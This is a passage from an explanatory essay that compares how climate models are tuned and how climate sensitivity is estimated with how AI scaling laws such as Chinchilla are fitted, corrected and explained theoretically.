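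A large increase in the mixing rate removed most of the excess sensitivity, but the sensitivity rose back to almost 5 °C as the group adjusted other parts of the model. Some of the changes that lowered it again made the Arctic sea ice too thin or left tropical land too dry. After also adjusting the clouds that form beneath a layer of warmer air, the modellers reached a compromise with a sensitivity of 2.8 °C.

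The tuned model matches recorded warming very well. In 100 simulations of the period since 1850, the observed temperature only occasionally falls outside their range. Both this agreement and the model's projection for the rest of this century are partly results of fitting. The 3 °C target used in the tuning came from the group's "collective experience" in 2014 rather than a calculation.

Mauritsen and Roeckner cite a survey of 23 modelling centres in which 35% called 20th-century warming an important target in developing their models and 30% said they would not consider it at all.

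### From one committee's range to a probability

In 1979 a committee under the American meteorologist Jule Charney put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, but did not say how likely the true value was to lie within that range. After three decades of larger models, the IPCC's 2013 report gave the same range, now with a probability of at least two in three.

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, took a different route. They did not simply collect sensitivities from climate models, partly because model results are not fully independent of the temperature record that modellers already know. They worked instead from three bodies of evidence:

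- studies of individual feedbacks, using satellites and detailed simulations of clouds
- the warming since the 19th century, compared with the forcing that caused it
- past climates, above all the last ice age, when the planet was colder and the air held less carbon dioxide

The feedback estimate for clouds over the tropical oceans combines measurement and judgement. These clouds shrink as the water below them warms, and satellite studies estimate the effect at 0.3 to 1.7 watts per square metre for each degree of local warming. Such regions cover a quarter of the globe, so their contribution to the global feedback is about 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.11. (About two-thirds of a bell-shaped distribution lies within one standard deviation of the average.) Sherwood and colleagues then raised the standard deviation to 0.16, a choice they describe as subjective, because clouds may respond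 differently to a century of warming than to the short-term changes satellites have observed.

They made similar allowances elsewhere. For clouds over land, they used the climate models' average feedback of 0.08 but widened the spread from 0.03 to 0.08 because the models simulate land climates poorly. For the high, spreading clouds above tropical storms, they chose a cooling effect of 0.20 with an equally large uncertainty, so the range includes zero.

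Numbers this small matter because, in the feedback formula, warming equals the forcing divided by the heat loss per degree that remains after the feedbacks. With the IPCC's central values, that heat loss is only 1.15 watts per square metre. An error of 0.11 either way gives a sensitivity between 2.9 and 3.6 °C, and an error of 0.16 gives 2.8 to 3.7 °C.

Sherwood and colleagues combined the three lines of evidence using Bayes' rule. They began with a broad range of possible sensitivities and weighted each value by how probable it made each piece of evidence. A value that fits one line of evidence but not the others gets little weight. The resulting range is too narrow if the lines of evidence share a hidden error, which they could because climate models play some part in interpreting all three.

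The result was a two-in-three chance that sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C. Under other reasonable assumptions, the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C. Strictly, these figures describe the warming extrapolated from the first 150 years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide, which approximates the equilibrium value. A sensitivity below 2 °C was hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence, and the cooling of the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5 °C.

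The IPCC's 2021 range is close to this, with a best estimate of 3 °C and at least a two-in-three chance that the value is between 2.5 and 4 °C. The lower end is one degree higher than Charney's, and the upper end is half a degree lower. The evidence for lowering the upper end has since been challenged.

### The models that ran too hot

Around 2019, modelling centres began submitting results to CMIP6, the sixth round of an international project in which climate models run the same experiments. Many of the new models were unusually sensitive. *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues, 2020) examined the first 29 and found that ten had sensitivities above 4.5 °C. Some projected 2.5 to 3 °C of warming under emissions scenarios designed to keep warming well below 2 °C.

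Tokarska and colleagues used recorded warming to test these models. Across the group, models that simulated faster warming in recent decades also projected more future warming, as expected if strong feedbacks drive both. The researchers therefore fitted a line to the models' results and used it to estimate future warming from the Earth's observed trend. This method, called an emergent constraint, relies on a fitted relationship, though one with a physical reason behind it.

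The choice of years mattered because of aerosols, the fine particles that come mainly from burning fossil fuels. Aerosols reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter, and nobody knows precisely how much greenhouse warming they have offset. In the models, their total cooling effect changed little after about 1980, so the warming trend since then should mostly reflect greenhouse gases.

The method's main result was to lower the middle estimate of the transient climate response from 1.95 to 1.60 °C. This response is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year for 70 years. It is smaller than the equilibrium sensitivity because the ocean is still taking up heat. The method also lowered the middle projection for 2050 under high emissions by more than 16%. Seven of the ten hottest models had warmed at a rate inconsistent with observations, which made their sensitivities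 look unlikely but did not rule them out.

The weak point is the pattern of ocean warming. From the 1980s the western tropical Pacific warmed strongly, while the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean cooled. Low clouds increased over the cool eastern waters and reflected more sunlight, which slowed global warming. Climate models generally simulate a more even pattern, with some extra warming in the eastern Pacific.

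Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues, in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming* (2024), tested how much this matters. They examined runs of eight models in which the atmosphere responded to observed sea temperatures. In these runs, even the highly sensitive models behaved like models of low sensitivity and matched the observed rate of warming. A highly sensitive model could therefore have warmed too fast because its pattern of ocean warming was wrong, not because its sensitivity was. If the eastern Pacific catches up with warming elsewhere, as most models project, the pattern effect will slow global warming less.

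This also affects the official range. According to Armour and colleagues, studies of recent warming were a primary reason the IPCC lowered its upper limits in 2021. The IPCC had judged it more likely than not that these studies' values were too low, but it could not yet say by how much.

Three of the scientists behind the 2020 constraint have since revised it. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to remove natural swings in the climate and extended the data to 2024. They conclude that estimates from trends ending in 2014 were about 0.3 °C too low. Using satellite measurements as well, they estimate a transient response of 1.9 to 2.6 °C, compared with the IPCC's range of 1.2 to 2.4 °C.

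### A test from space

The satellites measure Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it sends back to space. A stable climate has an imbalance close to zero. Loeb's *Earth’s Energy Imbalance* (2026) reports from NASA's instruments that the present imbalance is about 1 watt per square metre. It has more than doubled since 2000, growing by about 0.43 watts per square metre per decade. In March 2026, 44 researchers met in Germany to check this trend and estimated it at 0.3 to 0.5. The speed of the growth surprised scientists, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Why is Earth’s Energy Imbalance Growing?* (2026).

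Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, compared 30 CMIP6 models with the satellite record. Thirteen models agreed with the measured average imbalance from 2001 to 2025, but this overstates their accuracy because models tended to start too high and end too low, and those errors offset each other in the average. For the trend in the imbalance since 1985, 22 of the 30 models disagreed with observations.

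The mismatch does not show which part of the models is wrong. Historical runs in CMIP6 stop in 2014, and later years follow an assumed emissions scenario. Countries have cut aerosol pollution faster than the models assume, so some of the error may come from the inputs. Some may also come from how the models simulate clouds. Seiji Yukimoto of Japan's Meteorological Research Institute and colleagues found that 15 models underestimated the sunlight the Earth absorbs, especially after 2010. Yukimoto told Live Science that models may misjudge how clouds respond to changes in aerosols (*Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show*, 2026).

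There is evidence against that explanation, at least for low clouds. *How declining cloudiness is accelerating global warming* (Ceppi, 2026) attributes half of the growth in the imbalance since 2003 to a decline in low cloud. It attributes about 40% of that decline to a feedback from warmer seas, 21% to greenhouse gases acting on clouds more directly, 14% to cleaner air and 3% to natural variability, with the rest unexplained. Individual models vary widely, but on average they reproduce the decline. Ceppi concludes that whatever the models are missing lies elsewhere, perhaps in high clouds, water vapour or sea ice.

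The imbalance also bears on climate sensitivity, though its total growth is a poor guide. In a sensitive model, ice and clouds shrink quickly and the planet absorbs more sunlight, but the surface also warms quickly and radiates more heat, which offsets much of the gain. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025) therefore examined absorbed sunlight and emitted heat separately in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*. Satellites show large changes in both, while models with sensitivities below 2.5 °C show only weak ones. Every model with a sensitivity at or below 2.93 °C fell outside the measured range.

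Bimpiri and colleagues used the average size of the imbalance and found the best agreement for sensitivities of 3 to 5 °C. But they doubt that the models' weak trends mean sensitivity is higher than scientists think, and consider natural variability or wrong inputs more likely explanations. Gyuleva and colleagues think variability is probably not the main cause. Even after they filtered out natural swings, no model matched both the temperature trend since 1981 and the satellite trends since 2001. When they started both trends in 2001, one family of models matched both.

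More data may change this assessment again. *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* (Forster, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten-year average of the imbalance reached a record in 2025. Yet Loeb reports that the imbalance has recently fallen appreciably, as the Earth has radiated more heat. For now, the satellite record makes the low end of the IPCC's range harder to defend, and the case against the high end is weaker than it was in 2021.

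### How much can tuning hide?

A sceptic can argue that a model's agreement with past warming proves little, because its developers already knew how much warming had occurred. Mauritsen and Roeckner accept much of this argument, calling a reasonable match with the record a "necessary, but insufficient test" of a model's projections.

One reason is that errors can cancel. A model with high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling can show the same warming to date as a model with less of both. Their projections diverge in the future because aerosol pollution is unlikely to keep growing, while carbon dioxide accumulates. Earlier rounds of model comparison also contained fewer very sensitive models than chance variation would produce, possibly because modelling groups discarded some, as the Hamburg group did with its 7 °C version. If so, the agreement between models partly reflects what modellers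 expected to see.

Modellers reply that the physics limits how far they can adjust their models. To test how far errors could cancel out, Mauritsen and Roeckner used a much simpler model that imitates their full one. With a sensitivity of 7 °C, it warmed about 0.5 °C more than the real Earth. More than doubling the aerosol cooling corrected the total warming, but the simulated Earth was then too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then levelled off, while greenhouse forcing kept rising, so aerosols cannot offset greenhouse gases over the whole period. Several CMIP6 models with high sensitivity are also too cold in those decades.

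The Hamburg group failed to get its model's climate sensitivity much below 3 °C. Some of its attempts made the simulated sea ice or rainfall less realistic, though the most powerful adjustment, to the mixing rate, did not. The group also set no limits on individual feedbacks, so their total could be about right even if the individual values are wrong.

The energy imbalance is better evidence that tuning is weak than the hot models are. Modellers may well tune the total imbalance, but the separate trends in sunlight and heat differ greatly from model to model, so tuning has not forced them into agreement. The hot models' makers evidently did not force them to match recent warming, but nearly a third of modelling centres say they ignore 20th-century warming when tuning, so some may never have tried to match it.

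A model's match to the total warming of the past century is therefore weak evidence for its projections. The timing and geographical pattern of the warming, and the separate flows of sunlight and heat, are harder to adjust all at once, and current models have trouble reproducing each of them. Tuning mainly affects how much feedbacks, especially those from clouds, amplify the warming, and it does not change how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation.

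The parts of a warming projection come from four kinds of work:

- Derived: the logarithmic effect of carbon dioxide, the extra heat a warmer planet radiates, and most of the water-vapour feedback, provided that relative humidity stays roughly constant.
- Measured: the absorption lines of carbon dioxide, the strength of sunlight, the present state of the atmosphere, recorded warming, and traces of past climates.
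- Fitted: the constants in cloud and convection formulas, the overall sensitivity of some models, and the lines that connect past warming with future warming.
- Judged: which observations a model has to match, how wide the error bars on cloud feedbacks should be, how independent the lines of evidence are, and which future emissions to assume.

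## How are AI scaling laws fitted, and what do they say?

Researchers get all of a scaling law's constants from the losses of models they have already trained. They have no equivalent of the laboratory measurements of carbon dioxide that inform warming projections.

### From training runs to a curve

Researchers train many small models that differ in size and amount of training text, and record the loss each one reaches. They choose a formula with a few unknown constants and use a computer to find the values that best fit the recorded losses. To forecast a larger model's loss, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, they put the model's planned size and amount of data into the formula.

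Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017) used about 50 years of processor time to measure how a model's error changes with the amount of training data. They divided each training set into subsets, each about twice as large as the last, looked for the best model for each subset, and plotted its error against the amount of data on logarithmic axes. They did this for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Part of each curve was a straight line, which indicates a power law.

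Most theoretical work had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones lay between about 0.07 and 0.35. Models that predict the next word were at the bottom of that range. Doubling their training data cut the loss by about 4%, where an exponent of 0.5 would have cut it by 29%. Hestness and colleagues could not explain these values or find a way to change them. Better network designs lowered the loss at every dataset size but did not change the exponent.

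The straight line holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. The error should level off at a floor once there is enough data, though Hestness and colleagues had seen that floor only in toy problems.

### The first laws for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the power laws quoted in the first section. They trained transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They chose a power law because it fit the results visibly better than alternatives such as a logarithm. They left single-layer networks out of some fits because going from one layer to two caused a bump in the curve.

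"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) used formulas with no irreducible loss, although it acknowledged that the curves must level off eventually. It also estimated where its laws for compute and data would contradict each other. It recommended adding data only slowly as compute grew, so beyond a certain scale the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two curves crossed at around 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and the laws had to fail at or before that point. That scale was still far away in 2020, but the largest training runs have since used more than a hundred times as much compute.

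Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked a theory to explain their scaling laws. Without one, they wrote, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances" the laws "can be trusted".

### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that is still the usual starting point. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. People know the formula by the name of the model they built with it, Chinchilla:

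L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, with a fitted value of 1.69.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited amount of text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, and raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520. So:

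L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,870 + 410.7/2,520 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

That is about the loss of an even guess among seven tokens.

| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Twice the data | 0.083 | 0.134 | 1.91 |
| Twice the parameters | 0.066 | 0.163 | 1.92 |
| Twice both | 0.066 | 0.134 | 1.89 |
| No limit on either | 0 | 0 | 1.69 |

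Doubling the data doubles the compute and lowers the loss by about 0.03, which is 1.5% of the total loss but 12% of the reducible part.

The irreducible loss is the level at which the fitted curve flattens out. It lies below the loss of every model in the fit, and nobody has observed it. Its value depends on how the software splits text into tokens, so it isn't a constant of human language. For the same reason, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their own coefficients "do not have a fundamental meaning".

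The shape of the formula has some theory behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues started from a standard statistical argument that splits a predictor's error into three parts: the error of the best possible predictor, the extra error of the best predictor of a given size, and the extra error from imperfect training. Theory also suggested values near 0.5 for both exponents, at least for very simple networks and standard training methods, but Hoffmann and colleagues used the fitted values of 0.34 and 0.28.

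### How to spend a compute budget

A developer with a fixed compute budget must trade off model size against the amount of training text. In the Chinchilla formula, the best balance is where 1% more parameters would reduce the loss as much as 1% more text.

The two groups disagreed sharply on this question. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data", and developers built accordingly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

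Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.5, so model size and training data should each grow about 3.2-fold when compute grows tenfold. The gap between this rule and Kaplan's widens as compute increases. With a thousand times the compute, the model would be 155 times as large under Kaplan's rule and 32 times as large under Hoffmann's.

They reached this answer in three ways:

1. They trained models of each size for several different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.50.
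2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Models that were too small or too large did worse, so the losses formed a valley, and they located its bottom by fitting a parabola. The exponent was 0.49.
3. They calculated it from the fitted formula, where it equals β/(α + β). The exponent was 0.46.

They then tested the result by comparing Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with Gopher, which had 280 billion. For the compute that had gone into Gopher, the three methods gave an optimal size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and it also did better on nearly every other test. Chinchilla used about 190 times as much compute as the largest of the nine budgets, so this was a real extrapolation. But the comparison involved only two large models. It showed that 70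 billion parameters was a better use of the compute than 280 billion, but not whether 40 billion would have been better still.

### Why the two groups disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate schedule explained why their results differed from those of Kaplan's group, a reasonable guess that later experiments did not support. The learning rate sets how far the training software adjusts the parameters after each batch, and developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for all runs and measured losses partway through, while the rate was still high. This made training on small amounts of data look less effective than it could have been.

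Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, did over 900 training runs to find the cause. They first reproduced Kaplan's result, then made corrections one after another. These are their exponents for one of two datasets; the other gave similar values.

| Training and counting method | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
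| Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute in the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the fall in learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, and keep the learning rate constant after warm-up | 0.50 |

(The first value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's group had originally measured 0.88, and adjusted it for the size of their batches.)

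The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out understates the compute by about 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size, which was longer than the optimal training run for some small models. The batches were also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred adjustments in a whole run.

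Matching the learning rate decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann's group had thought this correction essential. The final experiment reached 0.50 without lowering the learning rate at all. It also counts against the explanation in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which attributes Kaplan's result to measuring losses early in training, before the models had converged. Porian and colleagues also measured losses partway through their runs and still got Chinchilla's exponent.

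Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained much of the disagreement with almost no new training. Kaplan's group had left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, because the results for networks of different depths then fell on a single line. These parameters are a small share of a large model, but they make up about half the total in a model with 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate results for models of the sizes Kaplan had studied, left out the vocabulary parameters, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary parameters.

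Leaving out the irreducible loss also distorted Kaplan's estimate of how quickly loss falls with compute. His group's unadjusted exponent was 0.057, while the Chinchilla formula gives 0.155 to 0.178 for the reducible part of the loss. When Pearce and Song left out the irreducible loss and counted parameters as Kaplan had, the Chinchilla curve gave an exponent just under 0.07.

Worryingly, a near-perfect fit did not reveal that Kaplan's slope was wrong. When Porian and colleagues reproduced his method, a straight line accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the best model size, compared with 99.7% after all the corrections. Kaplan's line would have bent at larger scales, because the vocabulary, a fixed warm-up and badly tuned settings all matter less as models grow. Nobody could see the bend in the range he had measured, and no theory suggested that a slope of 0.73 was odd.

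### The constants move

With the published constants, the formula from Chinchilla's third method gives an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla. This conflicts with the other two methods, which gave about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Chinchilla Scaling* for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They did not have the data, so they recovered it from a figure in the original paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 runs.

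| Quantity | Published fit | New fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 (0.02) |
| Loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Gain from doubling Chinchilla's data | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

This happened partly because Hoffmann's group averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting software stop before it had found the best constants. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The paper's narrow range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, had been a warning sign, since Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs.

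The two fits give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla but differ in their parameters and extrapolations. B is five times as large in the new fit, with a standard error more than half its value. A larger coefficient combined with a larger exponent produces almost the same curve over the measured range, so the data don't determine either one precisely. The curves separate outside that range. Unlimited scaling would lower Chinchilla's loss by another 0.25 in the published fit and by 0.16, about a third less, in the new fit.

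The recommendation to increase model size and data together has proved much more reliable than the published constants. The new fit gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size, which is closer to the other two methods' estimates than the original fit was. For Chinchilla's compute budget, it gives an optimal size of about 73 billion parameters, compared with 40 billion using the published constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the main results withstand sizeable perturbations.

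### What depends on the recipe

Even a correct fit describes one way of training on one kind of text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on other data and got exponents of 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code. The company DeepSeek found 0.58 on a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and attributed the higher exponent to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's models had seen some of the text more than once.

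The fitting method also affects the predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues used a measure of error that limits the influence of outliers. When they let outliers count for more, the formula fit the small runs too closely and predicted the large ones badly. They also noticed that their line curved slightly. Separate fits to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the results gave different projections, so the best model size for very large compute budgets may be even smaller than their rule implies. They left the curvature for later work.

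Developers today often ignore the figure of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects millions of users may therefore prefer to train a smaller model on far more text than this ratio would give, which raises the cost of training but lowers the cost of each answer. A scaling law can still help with that decision, but the developer has to apply it away from the best allocation of the training budget, where fewer runs may support it.

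### Formulas that bend

The Chinchilla formula simply adds the loss from limited size to the loss from limited data. This implies that doubling a given amount of data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Kaplan and colleagues had used a formula that combines the two differently:

L = [(N₀/N)^(α/β) + D₀/D]^β

Here N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants. Because the sum is inside the brackets, a small model gains less from extra data than a large one does. Both formulas are plausible and can fit a set of measurements closely.

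*Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the two. On one large collection of training runs, the Chinchilla formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss and the new one for 99.8%. But for models larger than those in the fit, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times that of the new formula, and for larger amounts of data it was more than twice as large. At the furthest extrapolation tested, both formulas did about equally badly.

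When several quite different models fit the same data about equally well, statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the idea to scaling laws. It also cites recent work on systematic biases in fitting parabolas, a technique central to Chinchilla's second method.

The most flexible formula so far comes from Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*. Its basic element is a power law that can change slope. In the simplest case, with one input x and one bend, it is:

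error = b × x^(−c) × (1 + (x^g ÷ d)^(1/f))^(−f)

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the error falls with exponent c. Once x^g is much larger than d, the exponent becomes c + g. The value of d determines where the bend lies, and f determines how sharp it is. The full formula combines many such elements and covers several inputs at once, including model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. It can also describe errors that fall and then rise again, as when a model trains too long on the same text.

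Adding constants to a formula usually improves its fit to old data but worsens its predictions of new data. Caballero and colleagues therefore judged formulas by their errors on larger runs left out of the fit. On Hoffmann's own data, the Chinchilla formula was off by about 1.7% and Caballero's by 0.4%. Caballero's formula was the most accurate in eight of nine language comparisons and 14 of 23 image comparisons.

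Caballero and colleagues also tested three simplified versions of their formula. Given enough bends, each could match any smooth curve as well as the full formula, yet most of their predictions were worse. Flexibility alone therefore doesn't explain the full formula's better predictions, which must come from its rules for combining the elements. One such rule is that a shortage of a single resource can keep the error from falling below a certain level. These rules partly serve the purpose of a theory, but the team took them mostly from patterns in earlier scaling curves and didn't derive them from how networks learn.

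Such formulas may suit reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for completing tasks. Researchers often measure progress by the share of tasks a model completes. This share must stay between zero and 100%, so a plain power law cannot describe the whole curve. The unified formula has a limit at each end. Caballero and colleagues report that it extrapolates accurately for reinforcement learning and for the amount of computation a model uses while answering.

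Caballero and colleagues also found a limit to prediction. They studied a puzzle in which a small network is given 40 binary digits and must learn that only four of them determine the answer. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, and then its error drops. The formula predicted this drop from earlier results. The researchers then simulated the same curve without random noise, as if they had averaged over infinitely many runs. Even then, the fit missed a bend unless some of the data came close enough to it.

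## Do patterns in the data explain the exponents?

Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the loss without changing its exponent, while different kinds of data had different exponents. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes this pattern as one that current theory only partly explains. If the data determine the exponent, a researcher could measure the right property of a collection of text and calculate the exponent from it, instead of fitting a loss curve. Several theories propose such a property.

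### Data on a surface

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, but almost any such list chosen at random looks like static. Photographs of one cup on a table differ mainly in angle, distance and lighting. If three numbers can describe those differences, the photographs lie on a three-dimensional surface inside the 3,072-dimensional space of all possible pictures. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and the number of independent directions along it is its intrinsic dimension, d.

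Sharma and Kaplan (2020) derived an exponent from d in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They assumed that the right answer varies smoothly along the surface, and that a network in effect divides the surface into patches and makes a simple approximation in each.

1. Cutting a d-dimensional surface into patches of side s takes about s^(−d) patches, so halving the side takes 2^d times as many.
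2. Each patch uses up some parameters. The number of parameters N therefore grows as s^(−d), and the side of a patch shrinks as N^(−1/d).
3. Networks built from a common type of unit, the rectified linear unit, approximate a curve by straight pieces. The gap between a smooth curve and a straight piece grows as s².
4. The loss grows as the square of that gap, so as s⁴.

Together these steps give

reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

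On a four-dimensional surface the exponent is 1, so doubling the parameters halves the loss. With 40 dimensions the exponent is 0.1, and halving the loss takes about a thousand times as many parameters. This may also explain why power laws hold over such a wide range of network sizes. In 40 dimensions, making the patches half as wide takes about a trillion times as many parameters, so even an enormous increase in size changes the network's resolution only slightly.

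To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks. They controlled the dimension by varying how many input numbers the teacher used to calculate its answer, from 2 to 19. They also measured the dimension inside the trained students, using the distances between each internal state and its nearest neighbours. Four divided by the exponent was close to the measured dimension throughout. Results from a small image classifier also fit the formula.

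Language did not fit nearly as well. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for model size implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of more than 90 inside a 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. This is consistent with the theory, because 4/d is only a minimum for the exponent. Data with extra structure can be easier to learn than its dimension suggests. For example, when Sharma and Kaplan added together a three-dimensional and a six-dimensional problem, the exponent matched six dimensions rather than nine, because the students could learn the two parts separately. But a minimum is a poor forecast, since a dimension of 90 implies only that ten times the parameters will cut the loss by at least 10%, while Kaplan's exponent gives 16%.

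The measurement is uncertain because the nearest-neighbour method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions. The activations of the model's first attention layer had a dimension of 50 to 80, which would have matched the theory, but Sharma and Kaplan did not count it because that layer does not capture what is needed for the model's prediction. Another problem, which they could not have known about in 2020, is that their theory describes the reducible loss, whereas the 0.076 comes from a formula with no irreducible part. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, which does allow for one, implies a dimension of only about 12, which makes the mismatch larger.

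### When more data only averages out noise

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, pointed out that the dimension affects the exponent only for the resource in short supply. A network with a thousand parameters and millions of training examples, for instance, is too small to capture the finer detail, so extra examples only reduce the random error in its parameters. The loss then approaches its final value with an exponent of 1, so ten times the data removes 90% of the remaining gap. The same exponent applies to the width of a very wide network trained on little data.

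Bahri and colleagues call this scaling variance-limited, and they measured exponents close to 1 for many combinations of image data and network design. In the other case, which they call resolution-limited, the resource being increased is also the scarce one. The network uses the added resource to resolve finer detail, and the exponent depends on the data. Language models have exponents far below 1, which puts them in this case.

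*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that both cases apply to a model at once, because the bottleneck resource has the data-dependent exponent and the others have an exponent of 1.

Bahri's team took a collection of photographs in 100 categories and merged the categories into broader ones, which changed the loss but not the exponent. Adding random noise to photographs changed the exponent considerably. The exponent therefore seems to reflect the inputs more than the network's task. Its link to dimension was weaker. Teacher and student networks again followed 4/d, but the relationship was unclear on real photographs.

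### The spectrum of a linear model

In a linear model, the features are fixed in advance and training sets only the weight of each. This makes the model simple enough to solve exactly. Statisticians can rank the directions in which the features vary from strongest to weakest, and the list of strengths is called the spectrum. Suppose the strength of the i-th direction is

i^(−(1 + a))

After a model learns the n strongest directions, its remaining loss comes from the others, whose strengths add up to an amount proportional to n^(−a). If a is 0.5, learning four times as many directions halves that loss. Bahri and colleagues showed that the loss in such a model falls with exponent a as either the amount of data or the number of parameters grows. They checked this on images of handwritten digits, using features from random networks.

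This comes close to what a forecaster would want, because a researcher can measure the spectrum before training the model. It also includes the dimension theory as a special case. The spectrum of smooth functions on a d-dimensional surface must fall off at some minimum rate, which is slower when d is larger. When the spectrum falls at that minimum rate, a is proportional to 1/d.

But a language model learns its own features during training, and the spectrum changes as it does. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics*, rigorous theory now covers linear models, models with random features and, very recently, shallow networks that learn features. The closest this theory comes to language is the model in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026), which predicts each token from the previous one alone and represents tokens by fixed random numbers. The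 paper's formulas closely matched experiments on two collections of real text, but a model that looks back only one token is very far from a modern language model.

### Skills in order of frequency

Predicting text requires many separate abilities, such as closing a quotation mark, adding two numbers or recalling a capital city. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that a network learns these abilities, which they call quanta, one at a time, each either completely or not at all, starting with the most frequently useful. In their model, the loss follows a power law if the frequencies with which the abilities are useful also follow one.

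Suppose each prediction needs exactly one skill, and the second most common skill comes up a quarter as often as the most common, the third a ninth as often, and so on. Suppose also that a network must see 100 examples of a skill to learn it.

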